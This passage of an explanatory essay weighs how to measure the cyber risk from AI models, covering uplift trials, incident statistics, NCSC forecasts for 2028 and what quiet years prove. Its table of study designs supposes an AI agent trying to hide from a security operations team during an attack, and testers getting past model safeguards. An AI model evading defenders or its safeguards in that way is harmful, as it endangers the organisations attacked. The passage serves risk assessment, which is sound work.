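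Cost may be one reason for the gap. If 20% of beginners succeeded without a model and 40% with one, a trial would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Testing three skill levels this way would take about 480 people, many of them expensive professionals. If the model instead raised the success rate from 2% to 4%, each group would need over 1,100 people.

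### Incidents with a denominator

Real incidents are the most direct evidence, but the published figures are mostly counts. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure between January and May 2026. Readers can't tell from this count how many attempts failed or how many attackers used AI.

Suppose a country records 100 successful attacks one year and 200 the next. If attempts rose from 10,000 to 100,000, the success rate fell from 1% to 0.2%, so defences stopped a larger share of attacks even though more succeeded. The response should then probably focus on making attacks more expensive. If attempts stayed at 10,000, the success rate doubled to 2%, and the defences need urgent attention.

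A better study would follow a random sample of organisations for several years and record serious attacks, including failed ones, and any losses. Before learning how much damage an attack did, investigators would judge whether the attacker had used AI, so that the damage couldn't influence their judgement. Decoy systems could help count attempts that nobody would otherwise notice.

Few governments are ready to collect such data, even for incidents caused by AI systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

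### What would each result mean?

| Study | Result that suggests the concern is overstated | Result that suggests it is understated |
|---|---|---|
| Range with a security operations team | The team stops nearly every run, even when the agent tries to hide | The agent usually reaches its goal before the team can cut it off |
| Start from outside the network | Models rarely get in without human help | Models get in nearly as reliably as they finish from inside |
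| Safeguards on | Skilled testers do no better than with an open-weight model | Testers with ordinary accounts repeatedly complete whole attacks |
| Uplift trial | People at every skill level gain little | Beginners complete attacks that previously took an expert |
| Incidents with a denominator | Attempts rise, but losses per organisation don't | Attempts, success rates and losses all rise |

Some results would be mixed. For example, if beginners gained a lot and experts gained nothing, the danger from ordinary criminals would increase while the danger from states stayed about the same.

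A reassuring result would also become a poor guide within a year, because models are improving quickly. An alarming result would hold for longer unless defences improved, because later models will probably be at least as capable.

### Forecasts that can be checked

Evidence is easier to get from forecasts that specify a date. The NCSC words its forecasts in fixed terms from a yardstick shared by British intelligence analysts. On that yardstick, "likely" usually means a probability of roughly 55–75%, "highly likely" means 80–90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

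The NCSC published several forecasts for 2028 in its annual report on 3 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in attacks on targets such as power stations, airports and hospitals. The agency is equally confident that Russia and China will use AI more routinely in cyber operations, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. In a lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

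| Forecast | Source and date | Due | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with almost no human involvement | Google, November 2026 | February 2027 | Investigators publish a case with technical evidence |
| AI shortens the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation ("almost certain") | NCSC, May 2025 | 2027 | Compare the typical delay across many flaws with the delay in 2025 |
| Open-weight models match Astra's cyber abilities | Haigh of the NCSC, December 2026 | End of 2027 | Run the best open model on Zero Energy |
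| AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure ("highly likely") | NCSC, November 2026 | 2028 | Investigators confirm what the malware used AI for |
| AI used to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale ("likely") | NCSC | 2028 | Agree now on what counts as "at scale" |
| Russia and China use AI more routinely ("highly likely") | NCSC, November 2026 | 2028 | Hard for outsiders to check |

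The ransomware forecast is less dramatic than some of its headlines. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* is fairly close to what the agency said, but "could cripple" goes further. The forecast would come true if a gang used AI-powered malware against one hospital, even if the hospital recovered the same day. Somebody also needs to define "AI-powered malware" in advance, or people will argue about which attacks count, as they might over the one on the Department for Work and Pensions.

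It would take a series of forecasts to establish whether the NCSC or a sceptic is better calibrated, but a single result should still move an undecided observer quite a lot. Suppose the NCSC gives the ransomware attack an 85% chance and the sceptic gives it 30%. If the attack doesn't happen by the deadline, that result was nearly five times as probable on the sceptic's view (70% against 15%). If it does happen, that result was nearly three times as probable on the NCSC's view (85% against 30%).

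Vaguer warnings provide even less evidence. Horne also spoke of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That phrase isn't one of the yardstick's terms, and the warning could be true even if no rise followed. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) reports that in June the intelligence agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI would probably increase cyber risk "over the coming months", but nobody can tell whether it did without an agreed measure of cyber risk.

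Forecasts of what models can do are easier to check than forecasts of harm. In January 2024, the NCSC said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. That period is over, but scoring the forecast properly would require estimating how many attacks would have happened without AI. AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy was much easier to score.

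### Why would a quiet year prove so little?

Amodei's warning about a botnet covers the period up to September 2027. If no such botnet has appeared by then, the warning will look less credible, but its absence will be weak evidence about catastrophic attacks in general.

In the earlier example, 20 successful attacks a year produced an expected loss of $20 million. A 1% yearly chance of a single $2 billion disaster has the same expected loss, but someone who looked only at the damage would see no sign of that risk in 99 years out of 100.

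Suppose one person thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year and another thinks it is 20%. A year without one has a probability of 98% on the first estimate and 80% on the second, so an observer who began undecided between them should then think the lower estimate only 55% likely to be right. After ten such years the figure would be about 88%, provided the risk had stayed constant. A catastrophe in the first year would change the observer's view much more, making the higher estimate 91% likely to be right.

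Long quiet periods are some evidence against predictions of catastrophe. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* is an interview with Joshua Saxe, who founded the team that tested the hacking abilities of Meta's most advanced models. It discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" predicted since the early 2000s never arrived. If the chance of such an attack had been 10% every year, the chance of getting through 25 years without one would be only about 7%. People who predicted one in 2005 were probably too pessimistic about human attackers.

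But most of those years passed before any model could complete an attack by itself, so they are poor evidence about what agents will do in 2027. A quiet year could also mean that defenders worked hard, that states capable of an attack had no reason to launch one, or that an intruder is already inside and waiting. Smaller incidents and near misses are more informative because there are enough of them to measure a trend, if someone also counts failed attempts.
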